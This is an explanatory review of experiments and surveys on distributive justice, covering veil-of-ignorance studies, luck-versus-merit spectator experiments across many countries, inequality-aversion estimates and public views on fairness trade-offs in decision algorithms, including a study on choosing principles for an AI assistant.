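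Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried several changes that might have led more groups to choose the difference principle. They expected people to pay more attention to the worst outcome if they stood to lose money, so they gave some groups a $40 credit for each member and had them choose a rule for dividing cuts to that credit. None of these 22 groups chose the difference principle, and six chose to maximize the average with no constraint. Another 18 groups knew when they chose a principle that they would have to earn their income at an unspecified task, which turned out to be correcting spelling mistakes. Fifteen of them chose a floor constraint and three chose a range constraint. When the researchers removed every mention of justice from the instructions, four of six groups still chose a floor.

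Rawls's question about how anyone would choose the floor also applies to these experiments. The average floor at the three North American sites was between about $10,300 and $11,300, slightly above the researchers' poverty line of $10,000. The highest floor available in the practice rounds was $13,000 or $14,000, so these groups do not seem to have been applying the difference principle in effect. Polish groups set much higher floors, averaging nearly $20,000. If a group named a floor that no distribution could meet, the researchers gave it the distribution with the highest floor, which the difference principle would also select. Some of the Polish choices may therefore be closer to Rawls's principle than the totals suggest.

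*Experimental Testing of the Rawlsian Difference Principle* (2014), a blog post, claims that Rawls conceded this result late in life, but the passage it quotes, from his 1995 introduction to *Political Liberalism*, doesn't fully support this. Rawls counts a view with a floor in place of the difference principle among the reasonable liberal views, but he still considers his own the most reasonable. He doesn't mention experiments, and a view can be reasonable without being the one everyone would choose behind the veil.

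### Caution or concern for others

Someone who chooses a high floor behind the veil may care about whoever ends up at the bottom, or may only be insuring herself. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, devised a way to separate these motives. (The study appeared in a journal in 2010 under the name Schildberg-Hörisch.) Students at the University of Mannheim divided 12 units of money between two positions. Each unit they took from the first position added only half a unit to the second, so the sensible choices ran from (12, 0), which has the highest total, to (4, 4), which is equal. The experiment had three versions:

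- **Known position:** The student held the first position and decided how much to give to a student in the second.
- **Veil:** The student chose a division before a random draw placed her in one position and another student in the other.
- **Gamble:** The student made the same choice and faced the same draw, but nobody held the other position.

The veil and the gamble carry exactly the same risk, so if people choose more equal divisions behind the veil than in the gamble, the reason must be that another person is affected. The table shows the average number of units students took from the first position, where taking 8 units produces equality.

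| | Known position | Gamble | Veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Women | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Men | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the move towards equality appears in the gamble, where there is nobody else to be fair to. Caution therefore explains much of the veil's effect, and nearly all of it for men. Women gave up significantly more behind the veil than in the gamble, which suggests they also cared about the other person. But only 40 women took part in the veil version, so the difference between the sexes is based on a small sample.

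Harsanyi measured utility by the risks people take, so someone who reasoned as he described would choose the same division behind the veil as in the gamble. Just over half of the men did this, but fewer than a quarter of the women.

Few people chose (4, 4), the division Rawls expected them to prefer. Behind the veil, 13.7 per cent chose it, compared with 4.2 per cent in the gamble. These choices do not show whether people wanted equality or the highest minimum, because (4, 4) offers both. To distinguish the two aims, the experiment would have needed an unequal division that gave both people more than 4.

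Support for maximin has varied widely in other experiments. Hörisch lists two in which about a fifth of participants made choices compatible with it, one from 1979 in which 52 per cent did, and one from 1993, with unpaid choices, in which between 65 and 83 per cent did. The veil can also lead people to favour a larger total. In *Chance versus choice*, Bone, Crosetto and colleagues describe an experiment on taxation in which people behind the veil cared more about efficiency and put tighter limits on the power to tax. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported that reasoning behind a veil led people to favour the greater good.

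The veil of ignorance more reliably makes people less selfish. Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian, in *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, found that people made less selfish choices about redistribution when they didn't know how their income compared with others', even after accounting for their beliefs and attitudes to risk. This is evidence that caution isn't their only motive. But people can be impartial without giving priority to the worst-off, as utilitarians are.

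Some people may also want to know why a person is badly off before they decide what she should get. Bone and colleagues put students at the University of York into groups of four. Each student had an even chance of good or bad luck and could earn more by staying for an extra 20-minute questionnaire. Before they knew their luck or whether they would stay, the students chose rules for sharing out a common fund. One rule compensated people for bad luck but let those who stayed keep what they earned by staying. The researchers found modest support for it, which suggests that neither full equality nor strict payment by results satisfied everyone. Simple maximin treats a low income the same whether it comes from bad luck or from leaving early.

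### When losing basic goods is costly

Teng, Wang and Yang argue in *Justice, What Money Can Buy* that experiments with small sums miss Rawls's point, because a student who drew the worst position in these experiments only received less pocket money, whereas Rawls's parties risk losing things they need for their whole lives. They therefore tried to include something like a primary good in their laboratory experiment.

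Students at National Taiwan University chose among divisions of money from (240, 0) to (80, 80). As in Hörisch's experiment, half of any money moved from the first position to the second was lost. Afterwards they did a paid task, earning 30 units for each on-screen slider they moved to its exact midpoint. They completed about 13 sliders in two minutes when a number showed the slider's position, and fewer than six when it did not. The number was the primary good because it helped people earn money, which they could use for whatever they wanted.

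In the harshest version, a student saw the number only if she had received at least 75 units from the division. Only (80, 80) let both people see it, and 54.1 per cent chose that division, compared with 14.3 per cent when everyone could see the number regardless of their share. Teng and colleagues conclude that a majority follow the difference principle when losing primary goods is serious enough.

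The trouble is that Harsanyi would also have recommended (80, 80). For someone with an equal chance of either position, the calculation is as follows:

1. Choosing (80, 80) over (240, 0) lowers her expected share of the money from 120 to 80, a loss of 40.
2. It also raises her chance of seeing the number from one half to certainty.
3. Seeing the number is worth about 7.35 extra sliders, or 220 units, so the extra half chance is worth about 110.
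4. Her expected earnings therefore rise by about 70 units.

Anyone who could complete at least three more sliders with the number would earn more on average by choosing equality. Teng and colleagues found that two-thirds of those who chose (80, 80) were also maximising their own expected utility. They regard this as support for Rawls because they read the difference principle as a rational way to secure primary goods. But when the same division is best under both maximin and average utility, choosing it is not evidence for one over the other.

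A version with a lower threshold distinguishes maximin from expected utility maximisation. When 35 units were enough to see the number, (160, 40) let both people see it and had a higher total than (80, 80). Maximin still selects (80, 80), while someone maximising her expected earnings should choose (160, 40). Expected utility helped to predict what students chose in this version, but a preference for maximin did not. A minority chose (80, 80), and none of them was maximising her expected utility, so they favoured it for other reasons.

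Teng and colleagues also tried a milder version without a threshold, in which the division determined how precisely each person had to place the sliders. A student could expect to complete almost as many sliders under the equal division (11.6) as under the most unequal one (12.1). Even so, only 35 per cent chose equality, compared with 21 per cent in a version where the division affected only money. With about 40 students in each version, the difference could be due to chance.

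These results support Rawls's claim that people become more protective of the worst position when it is terrible. They give less support to his claim that people care little about anything above the minimum.

Few participants followed the difference principle behind the veil of ignorance in a 2004 experiment by Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen. According to Teng and colleagues, 60 per cent followed it when people knew their positions, had to agree unanimously and would lose heavily if they did not agree. Under those conditions, the person at the bottom can refuse any deal that is bad for her. This resembles Rawls's argument that whoever would gain least has a veto, and it suggests that bargaining may lead people to choose maximin more readily than uncertainty does.

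### When the odds are known or the veil lifts

Rawls's parties don't know how likely they are to be rich or poor, but most experimenters tell participants the odds, which may greatly affect what they choose. In *The Prince and the Pauper*, Leong (2014) asked 195 people to imagine being one of two identical twins, separated at birth, one of whom grew up rich and the other poor, and to choose how to divide the rich twin's $1 million. When they had a 20 per cent chance of being the rich twin, 65 per cent chose an equal split. When the chance was 80 per cent, only 24 per cent did, and 55 per cent let the rich twin keep $800,000.

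The questions were hypothetical and unpaid, but the pattern helps explain why Rawls assumed that people choosing principles of justice would not know their odds of ending up in each position. A person who knows that she will probably be rich can favour the rich even if she does not know exactly who she will be. Harsanyi avoids this problem by assuming that the person choosing has an equal chance of being anyone in the society.

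Vuletich, Gray and Payne (2023), in *People's preferences for inequality respond instantly to changes in status*, ran two experiments with a total of 138 participants in a simulated society. Participants first voted on how to distribute rewards without knowing their own positions, and preferred inequality that favoured those at the top. A game of chance then gave each of them a status, which changed repeatedly over five rounds. Once they knew their positions, participants disagreed about the inequality.

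The preference for inequality counts against the idea that impartial people want equal outcomes. Its implications for maximin are less clear, because maximin allows the top to have more whenever that helps the bottom. The preference is also compatible with a floor constraint, since Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups usually guaranteed a minimum and set no ceiling. Because status depended on chance, participants could hardly have seen the larger rewards at the top as payment for harder work.

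Once people knew their status, those at the top were content with what the group had chosen, and those at the bottom wanted more equality. People's preferences changed when their status changed, and the gap between the two groups' preferences widened as inequality grew. Rawls argued that people should agree only to principles they could keep to in the worst position. By that standard, the participants in this study chose badly, because those who landed at the bottom soon wanted to change the rule.

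### Principles for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an artificial assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some with many trees and some with few. A bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus. Except in the fourth study, the researchers told participants that the other three members were people, though they were computer programs.

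Each participant chose which of two instructions an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richer fields. People in the veil condition chose before learning which field they had, while people in the control condition already knew.

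The researchers used odds ratios to compare the conditions. For example, if half of the controls chose to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of people behind the veil did. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the worst-off principle, with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Study | Participants analysed | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
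| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat of the basic version | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Participants harvested trees in a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew that the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 196 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The larger studies give the most reliable estimates, so the effect is probably closer to 2 or 3 than to 9. In the fifth study, people still saw bar charts of what each principle would do, but not the wording about disadvantaged players. People behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than controls when explaining their choices, but they were not significantly more likely to choose the principle that favours the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that moral reasoning may affect people's choices less when the principles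 are not described in words. People may also have taken the word "disadvantaged" as a hint about which answer was the decent one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups mostly chose a floor even when justice was not mentioned, but they had discussed their choice and knew what each principle did.

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants would now gain by switching principles. Within this group in study 2, 66 per cent of veil participants who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of controls. Of those in the group who had first chosen the largest harvest, only 29 per cent of veil participants and 33 per cent of controls kept theirs.

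Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that people who choose behind the veil to help the worst-off stand by that choice. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by standing by it. The two groups also differed from the start. Someone in the control group who had a poor field and chose to help the disadvantaged may have been helping herself, and would then have reason to switch when she moved to a rich field. People behind the veil couldn't know that the principle would benefit them, so those who chose it were more likely to believe in it already. Some of the gap between 66 and 30 per cent may therefore reflect who chose the principle rather than a change in anyone's commitment.

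The study also revived the dispute about motives. The researchers asked people to explain their choices and noted who mentioned fairness or equality. In study 1, whether people mentioned either one accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and less than 3 per cent for political orientation. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

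That comparison is biased towards fairness. People explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call it fair whatever her motive was. Risk attitudes were measured with separate questions unrelated to the harvest. Study 4 also raises doubt about the fairness explanation, because people chose the worst-off principle more often behind the veil even when they knew they were playing with computer programs, which gain nothing from extra trees. They may have been insuring themselves, as Hörisch's students did in the gamble, or applying a habit of fairness where it helped nobody. Hörisch's design is a better test of motive because it compares people's choices with and without another person present, rather than relying on their explanations.

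The limited choice of principles makes it hard to say which objective people wanted. Weidinger and colleagues did not offer equal harvests or the largest total harvest with a guaranteed minimum, and they suggest that later studies include both. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum was by far the most popular rule. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, helping the players with the fewest trees also narrowed the gap between players, so someone who wanted equality would have chosen the same instruction as someone who wanted maximin.

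## Whether people want equal outcomes in society

A person behind a veil of ignorance doesn't know who will be rich or why. In ordinary life people have opinions about both, and they may care more about the reasons for a gap than its size. Many people call inequality a serious problem, yet when researchers ask them to describe an ideal society, they describe an unequal one. *Why people prefer unequal societies* (Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom, 2017) explains this by arguing that people object to the unfairness that often accompanies inequality, not to inequality itself, and that they prefer fair but unequal shares to equal but unfair ones.

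### Ideal distributions

Much of the evidence comes from a survey of 5,522 Americans that Michael Norton and Dan Ariely published in 2011. Bloom gives the main figures in *People Don't Actually Want Equality. They Want Fairness*. Respondents thought the poorest 40 per cent of Americans owned 9 per cent of the country's wealth and the richest 20 per cent owned 59 per cent. The actual shares were 0.3 per cent and 84 per cent. In the respondents' ideal society, the richest fifth had about three times as much wealth as the poorest fifth.

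Ariely points out that this ideal is more equal than Sweden. Bloom replies that a ratio of three to one is still not equality. Both are right, and the survey suggests that Americans want less inequality than they have, but not full equality.

Macchia and Ariely (2021), in *Eliciting preferences for redistribution across domains*, asked more than 5,000 Americans about education and health as well as wealth. Respondents imagined joining a country at a random income level, then divided each good among five income groups. The table shows the average percentage they gave to the poorest and richest fifths. Under full equality, each fifth would receive 20 per cent.

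| | Poorest fifth, estimated | Richest fifth, estimated | Poorest fifth, ideal | Richest fifth, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 6 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| Good educational resources | 11.5 | 29.8 | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Healthy people | 14.4 | 24.0 | 16.9 | 21.6 |

People wanted health and education to be nearly equal but accepted a ratio of almost four to one in wealth. Starmans and her colleagues could explain the difference by arguing that people can earn wealth, whereas hardly anyone thinks a child has earned a better school. But the result is also consistent with people valuing equality in some goods and not in others, in line with Walzer's spheres of justice.

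The wording of the wealth question may also have made answers less equal. Respondents could give a poorer group more health or education than a richer one, but not more wealth, so careless answers could only make the wealth results more unequal. This is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 10 versus 38. The averages also do not show how many people wanted full equality, since a mix of strict egalitarians and people with very unequal ideals could produce the same figures.

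### Children and equal shares

Bloom also uses studies of children. The psychologists Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson told children aged six to eight that two boys, Dan and Mark, had cleaned their room and would get five erasers as a reward. Most of the children wanted the experimenter to throw the fifth eraser away, even when neither boy would find out that the other had got more. When the children heard that Dan had done more work, they were happy to give him three and Mark two.

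Bloom concludes that the children wanted fairness, and that equal work was the reason for equal pay. Yet these children leveled down, destroying something useful because they had no good reason to give it to one boy over the other. That is close to the egalitarian argument that equal shares are the default. The study shows that children will make exceptions to equality, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to it.

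Bloom describes research led by Mark Sheskin in which younger children preferred one treat for themselves and none for another child to two treats each. These children wanted to come out ahead, which is a preference for neither fairness nor equality. In 2010 Ingvild Almås and three colleagues reported that most Norwegian fifth-graders were strict egalitarians who ignored differences in performance, while most older teenagers rewarded better performance. The teenagers may have learned to do this from growing up in Norway, or they may have become better at weighing several considerations.

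### Earnings from luck and from performance

Survey respondents have to imagine why some people are richer than others, but in a spectator experiment the researchers control the reason. For *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians as spectators. Each decided the pay of two real workers who had completed an online task. One worker started with $6 and the other with nothing, and the spectator could redistribute the money but couldn't keep any.

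Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the worker with the $6. Others learned that this worker had been more productive. For a third group, a lottery had again picked the winner, but the other worker received only $1 for every $2 the spectator took from the winner. The researchers used the Gini index to measure the inequality that remained. For two people, this is the difference between their incomes divided by the total, so (6, 0) scores 1, (4, 2) scores 0.33 and (3, 3) scores 0.

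| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Average Gini, luck | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Average Gini, performance | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Average Gini, luck with costly redistribution | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Equal split, luck | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Equal split, performance | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Equal split, luck with costly redistribution | 58.1% | 76.0% |

In both countries, spectators accepted much more inequality when it came from performance. Most apparently thought that the better worker deserved more. They could not have been trying to preserve an incentive, because the workers had not known in advance what the task would pay. The result is good evidence that people distinguish fair from unfair inequality.

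The spectators still took a good deal from the better worker. The American Gini of 0.56 means that the less productive worker received about $1.30 of the $6 on average, and the Norwegian figure means about $2. The spectators knew who had done better but not by how much, so some may have thought the whole $6 was too large a reward for what could have been a small difference.

Almås and colleagues use these choices to estimate how many people hold each of three views. They count people as egalitarians if they split the money equally even when one worker had performed better, which describes 15.3 per cent of Americans and 35.6 per cent of Norwegians. Libertarians, who let a lottery winner keep everything, made up 29.4 per cent of Americans and 13.8 per cent of Norwegians. Meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck, were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5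 and 42.5 per cent. Each spectator faced only one situation, so the researchers had to infer the share of meritocrats by comparing the choices of different people.

More than a third of Norwegians split the money equally, which is evidence against the claim that inequality itself bothers nobody. Some of them may have had another reason, such as thinking that a short online task mostly measures luck. The libertarians are also a problem for the thesis that people want fairness. If letting a lottery winner keep all $6 counts as fair, the thesis predicts very little until we know what each person considers fair.

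Nationality made more difference than politics. Norwegian conservatives left an average Gini of 0.32 across the three situations, compared with 0.40 for American non-conservatives. People who are likely to become business leaders may be more tolerant of inequality than the public. In *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026) found that MBA students at an Ivy League university accepted more inequality than the average American, whether it came from luck or merit.

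### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) presented early results from a similar experiment with about 65,000 people in 60 countries. Changing the source of inequality from luck to performance raised the average Gini by 0.26, while a 50 per cent cost of redistribution raised it by only 0.05. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper article about a later version, gives average Ginis of 0.37 for luck, 0.68 for performance and 0.42 for costly redistribution. In both sets of figures, changing the source of inequality had at least five times the effect of making redistribution costly.

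The countries differed most over luck. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from luck, followed by Canadians and the Dutch, while Indians, Vietnamese and Chinese accepted the most. The order was quite different for performance, where people in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi accepted the least inequality and people in China, Estonia and Vietnam the most. Whether inequality came from luck or performance mattered least in India and China and most in Australia and Canada.

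The researchers published the study in September 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *Luck or merit?*, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. This makes it hard to argue that people everywhere share one merit-based idea of fairness. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, around 30 per cent of participants worldwide were strict egalitarians, but we should treat that figure as rough because the article's account of China is hard to reconcile with the press release.

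In China, acceptance of inequality due to luck extends to children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided how to pay two children who had done the same task. The Norwegians were far more inclined to equalise the payments. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says the Chinese accepted almost as much inequality from luck between five-year-olds as between adults. He can only speculate about the reasons, and points out that "luck" may mean different things in different cultures.

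People in more unequal countries left more inequality in place in the experiment. Their views may help keep those countries unequal, or they may have come to accept what they see around them. If the second explanation is right, the finding does little to justify the existing distribution.

People can think that a better worker should earn more and still reject most of the inequality in their own country. Almås and colleagues found that in most of the 60 countries people consider existing inequality unfair, and that support for reducing it is widespread, with the United States the most striking exception. In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, Bechert and Osberg (2026) examine beliefs about fair pay gaps. They distinguish egalitarian majorities within countries from inegalitarian minorities and ask how the minorities' preferences come to influence policy.

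### Equal pay for equal work, or more pay for better work

Rewarding merit involves two principles that can conflict. People who perform equally well should get the same, and people who perform better should get more. Suppose two workers did equally well, a third did worse, and the employer has one bonus that can't be divided. Giving the bonus to one of the better workers rewards good work but treats equal performers unequally. Giving it to nobody treats them alike but leaves them with no more than the third worker.

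In *What is fair?*, Dwenger, Sjursen and Vietz (2024) had Americans choose between the two principles in a large experiment. Preferences varied widely, and people gave up substantial amounts of their own money to act on their preferred principle. Republicans were more likely to favour paying more for better work. The researchers then planned a study with 6,000 spectators, registered as *Fair versus Unfair Inequality* (Dwenger, Sjursen and Vietz, 2025), which would vary the personal cost to find the level at which people abandon their principle.

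The experiment shows that even people who believe in merit disagree about which inequalities are fair. It doesn't measure how many people want equal outcomes, since someone who insists on equal pay for equal work may be willing to pay unequal work unequally.

### Beliefs about who deserves what

Cavaillé's *Fairness Reasoning and Demand for Redistribution* (2023) includes a survey question about two secretaries among its evidence for a shared norm of merit. The secretaries are the same age and do practically the same job, but the better-paid one is quicker and more reliable. In every country surveyed, more than four in five respondents thought the difference in pay was fair. Cavaillé argues that people in Western democracies agree on the norm but disagree about how often real incomes follow it.

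Meritocrats therefore need a view about what makes people rich. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, globally, people think luck plays a larger part than merit. NHH's *New paper in PNAS* summarises answers from more than 26,000 people in 60 countries about whether the rich are richer because they have been more selfish. In most countries, the most common answer was strong agreement.

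Harrs found that beliefs about the causes of inequality strongly affected meritocrats' support for welfare policies but had a much weaker effect on other people's. During the coronavirus pandemic, support for these policies shifted more because people's beliefs changed than because their ideas of fairness did. A survey that finds high support for redistribution may therefore be measuring beliefs about luck, and support could fall if those beliefs changed.

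People may also judge merit without looking far into its causes. Andre (2021) let Americans reward workers whose circumstances had encouraged or discouraged effort. They rewarded the effort of advantaged and disadvantaged workers identically. Some believed, on reflection, that this was fair. Others understood that circumstances had shaped the workers' choices but didn't adjust for them, because they couldn't tell what the disadvantaged workers would have done with better opportunities. Rawls and many egalitarians would say that much of what these judgements reward as merit is luck.

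Uncertainty can also lead people to choose equal outcomes. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* argues that someone who wants to reward performance may split money equally when she can't tell whether a gap in outcomes reflects performance or luck. In that case, she splits it equally to avoid an unfair inequality rather than because she values equality for its own sake.

### Estimates of inequality aversion

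The costly version of the American and Norwegian experiment gives a rough lower limit for the inequality-aversion parameter, e. Spectators who wanted to redistribute could choose (4, 1) or (2, 2), among other options:

1. At e = 0, only the total counts, so (4, 1) is better than (2, 2).
2. At e = 1, the formula adds up logarithms. Since 4 × 1 = 2 × 2, the two options tie.
3. At any higher value, (2, 2) is better.

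By this measure, the 58.1 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Norwegians who chose (2, 2) had an e of at least 1. If we count the $2 each worker received for taking part, the options become (6, 3) and (4, 4), and the lower limit rises to 2. The experiment gives no upper limit on e, because (2, 2) is also the maximin choice.

Surveys have produced more precise estimates of inequality aversion. Fredrik Carlsson, Dinky Daruvala and Olof Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, had people choose between imagined societies with different incomes. The median inequality aversion was between 2 and 3, but this may partly reflect respondents' caution about their own prospects. For health, Matthew Robson, Miqdad Asaria and colleagues (2017), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, surveyed 246 people and found a median inequality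 aversion of 10.95.

The health figure implies a fairly moderate weight, though it looks far more extreme, because healthy life expectancy differs much less between rich and poor than income does. An e of 10.95 makes a gain for the poorest fifth of people in England count only six to seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth. For income, an e of 2 makes an extra pound for one person count 25 times as much as an extra pound for someone with five times their income.

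In the earlier choice between benefits of (100, 100, 40) and (60, 60, 45), the first is better if e is 2 or 3, while the second is better if e is 10.95, as it is under maximin. But with 1,000 better-off people for each person at the bottom, the first would be better even if e were 10.95. The typical respondent in these surveys gives considerable priority to the worse-off but would still let large enough gains to others outweigh that priority.

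People's choices also give reason to doubt that any single value of e describes them well. When redistribution is free, anyone with an e above zero should split $6 equally, whatever caused the gap. Yet 53.5 per cent of Americans did so when the gap came from a lottery, and only 15.3 per cent when it came from a difference in performance. Almås and colleagues point out that a utilitarian would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. The same is true of someone who follows the priority view or maximin, because all these principles are based on how much people have, regardless of how they got it.

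### Equality, maximin and guaranteed minimums

A minority of people in Norway and the United States, the two countries with precise figures, support equal outcomes as a general aim. That minority is large in Norway. In both countries, many more people want equality when luck alone explains a gap. Americans also want something close to equality in health and education. A policymaker who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to consider which good she was distributing and what had caused the gap.

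The evidence against maximin as a popular principle is in some ways stronger. In the performance version of the experiment, the total was fixed and the extra pay motivated nobody, so inequality didn't benefit the worker who received less. Maximin, like equality, would therefore have required an equal split, but most people chose an unequal one. The ideal distributions of wealth raise the same difficulty for maximin, because respondents were dividing a fixed 100 per cent. They may have assumed that unequal rewards would make the country richer and so help the poor, but the survey didn't ask. None of these studies offered an unequal option that left the worst-off person with more than an equal split would, so respondents who would accept inequality only to help the worst-off couldn't show that preference.

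Support for a guaranteed minimum is harder to judge from this evidence. Bloom agrees with Frankfurt that people are troubled most by the poor having too little, and the groups that chose principles behind a veil of ignorance mostly wanted a guaranteed minimum. But in the spectator experiments, a worker who got nothing missed out on only a few dollars, so the spectators' choices don't show how people respond to need. An ideal share of 10 per cent of wealth for the poorest fifth doesn't set a minimum either, because whether that share is enough to live on depends on how rich the country is.

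Research on welfare suggests that many people would attach conditions to a minimum. Cavaillé describes an experiment by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, who asked Americans and Danes whether the state should tighten the requirements for a man to receive benefits. Some respondents read that he was fit and healthy but had no motivation to work. Others read that he had always had a job until he was injured at work and wanted to return. Given these descriptions, Americans and Danes gave almost the same answers, despite their very different welfare states. Cavaillé takes this as evidence of a norm of reciprocity, under which people are willing to support those who contribute when they can. A strict floor constraint guarantees the minimum to everyone, including people who are able to work but unmotivated.

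## What the public wants from decision algorithms

Because an algorithm's error rates are known, researchers can ask people how much accuracy they would give up to make those rates more equal. Nearly all the surveys that do this come from the United States. Some find majorities in favor of equality, and others find large majorities in favor of accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from which options each survey offered and how it described them.

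### Accuracy against equal impact

*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between two kinds of algorithm. An equal treatment algorithm ignores characteristics such as sex and race, but makes more mistakes about some groups than others. An equal impact algorithm serves the groups equally well, but makes more mistakes overall.

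They illustrate the conflict using a bank with 20 loan applicants in two groups. If the bank lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 55 per cent, it makes 6 mistakes and approves 83 per cent of the reliable borrowers in one group but 60 per cent in the other. Lowering the threshold to 30 per cent raises the second group's rate to 80 per cent, but the bank then makes 9 mistakes. Using the lower threshold only for the disadvantaged group would reduce the mistakes to 7, but the bank would be treating people differently because of their group, which the law may forbid.

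In the first study, 1,975 Americans each judged 12 cases about lending, insurance or health care, making 23,700 choices in all. The researchers varied the details of each case at random. People chose the equal impact algorithm 53.5 per cent of the time, but the share depended heavily on how much less accurate it was and how badly the other algorithm treated the disadvantaged group.

| Percentage points | Support for equal impact when it costs this much accuracy | Support for equal impact when the other algorithm's gap is this large |
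|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 47% |
| 10 | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 39% | 61% |

Some participants may have misread the figures. A statement that women are "20% more likely to be misclassified" could mean that their error rate is 20 percentage points higher or a fifth higher. Mourali and colleagues therefore ran a second study, using only the lending case, in which they told 594 people how many mistakes were made per 100 applicants. The equal treatment algorithm judged 90 of every 100 applicants correctly. In the version with the widest gap, it wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. The equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups.

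Support for equal impact was 83 per cent when it reduced accuracy by 2 points, 68 per cent at 5 points, 38 per cent at 10 and 15 per cent at 15. The researchers dropped a 20-point condition because of a typing error in the survey. Support rose with the size of the gap that equal impact would close, from 29 per cent for a gap of 4 points to 50 per cent for 10 and 73 per cent for 20.

These figures don't show whether respondents wanted equality or wanted to help the worse-off group, because the equal option did both. It lowered wrongful refusals of qualified women from 25 per cent to 15, so someone who cared only about the worst-off group would have chosen it too. The wider the gap, the more women gained by closing it. To separate the two motives, the survey would have needed another option, such as an algorithm that wrongly refused 10 per cent of qualified men and 14 per cent of qualified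 women. Both groups would do better than at 15 per cent each, but the rates would be unequal.

People who said in a questionnaire about justice that society should look after those in need were more likely to choose equal impact, as were people who believed in equal shares. The link with need was stronger in both studies, which suggests that concern for the disadvantaged group explains part of the support for equal impact.

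Who is harmed by the lost accuracy also matters. If there are as many qualified women as qualified men, both algorithms in the widest-gap version wrongly refuse 15 per cent of qualified applicants on average. The equal impact algorithm's extra mistakes must then all be loans to people who won't repay. Participants were weighing a gain for women against a loss for men and a loss for the bank, and they had read in the survey that accuracy raises the bank's profits. They might be less willing to give up accuracy if the extra mistakes were missed cancers.

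*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 Americans in which far fewer people chose equality. Participants chose among four algorithms, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but otherwise gave correct results to one that did not favour brunettes but gave highly incorrect results. In a case about prison sentences, 80 per cent of participants chose one of the two options that put accuracy first, compared with 78 per cent for medical insurance, 75 per cent for mortgages and 68 per cent for hiring.

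Hair colour probably explains some of the difference between the two surveys' results. Blondes have no history of exclusion from mortgages, so there was no injustice to correct. The researchers also described bias as "favoring" one group to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer. But the results are more similar than they look, because removing the bias completely made the results "highly incorrect", and Mourali and colleagues also found little support for equality when it reduced accuracy that much.

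### Advertising food stamps

*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey based on a real budget decision. GetCalFresh, an online service run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food stamps. It finds many of them through Google advertisements, and spent about $400 a day on these in San Diego County. About 23 per cent of adults in poverty in the county mainly speak Spanish, but only about 7 per cent of the people who applied through the advertisements did.

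Reaching Spanish speakers cost more. The researchers ran real campaigns in both languages and estimated how many applications a day's budget would produce.

| Share of budget on English and Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 80% and 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 0% and 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

On these figures, the service could make Spanish speakers 23 per cent of its applicants by spending about 41 per cent of the budget on Spanish advertisements. It would then get about 31 applicants a day instead of 39.

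Koenecke and colleagues put choices like these to 1,532 Republicans and Democrats. Participants saw different costs, some real and some invented, and compared six ways of spending the budget, two at a time. In the version based on the table, an estimated 27 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans most preferred the option with the most applicants. In a version where Spanish speakers were cheaper to reach, the estimates were 26 and 46 per cent.

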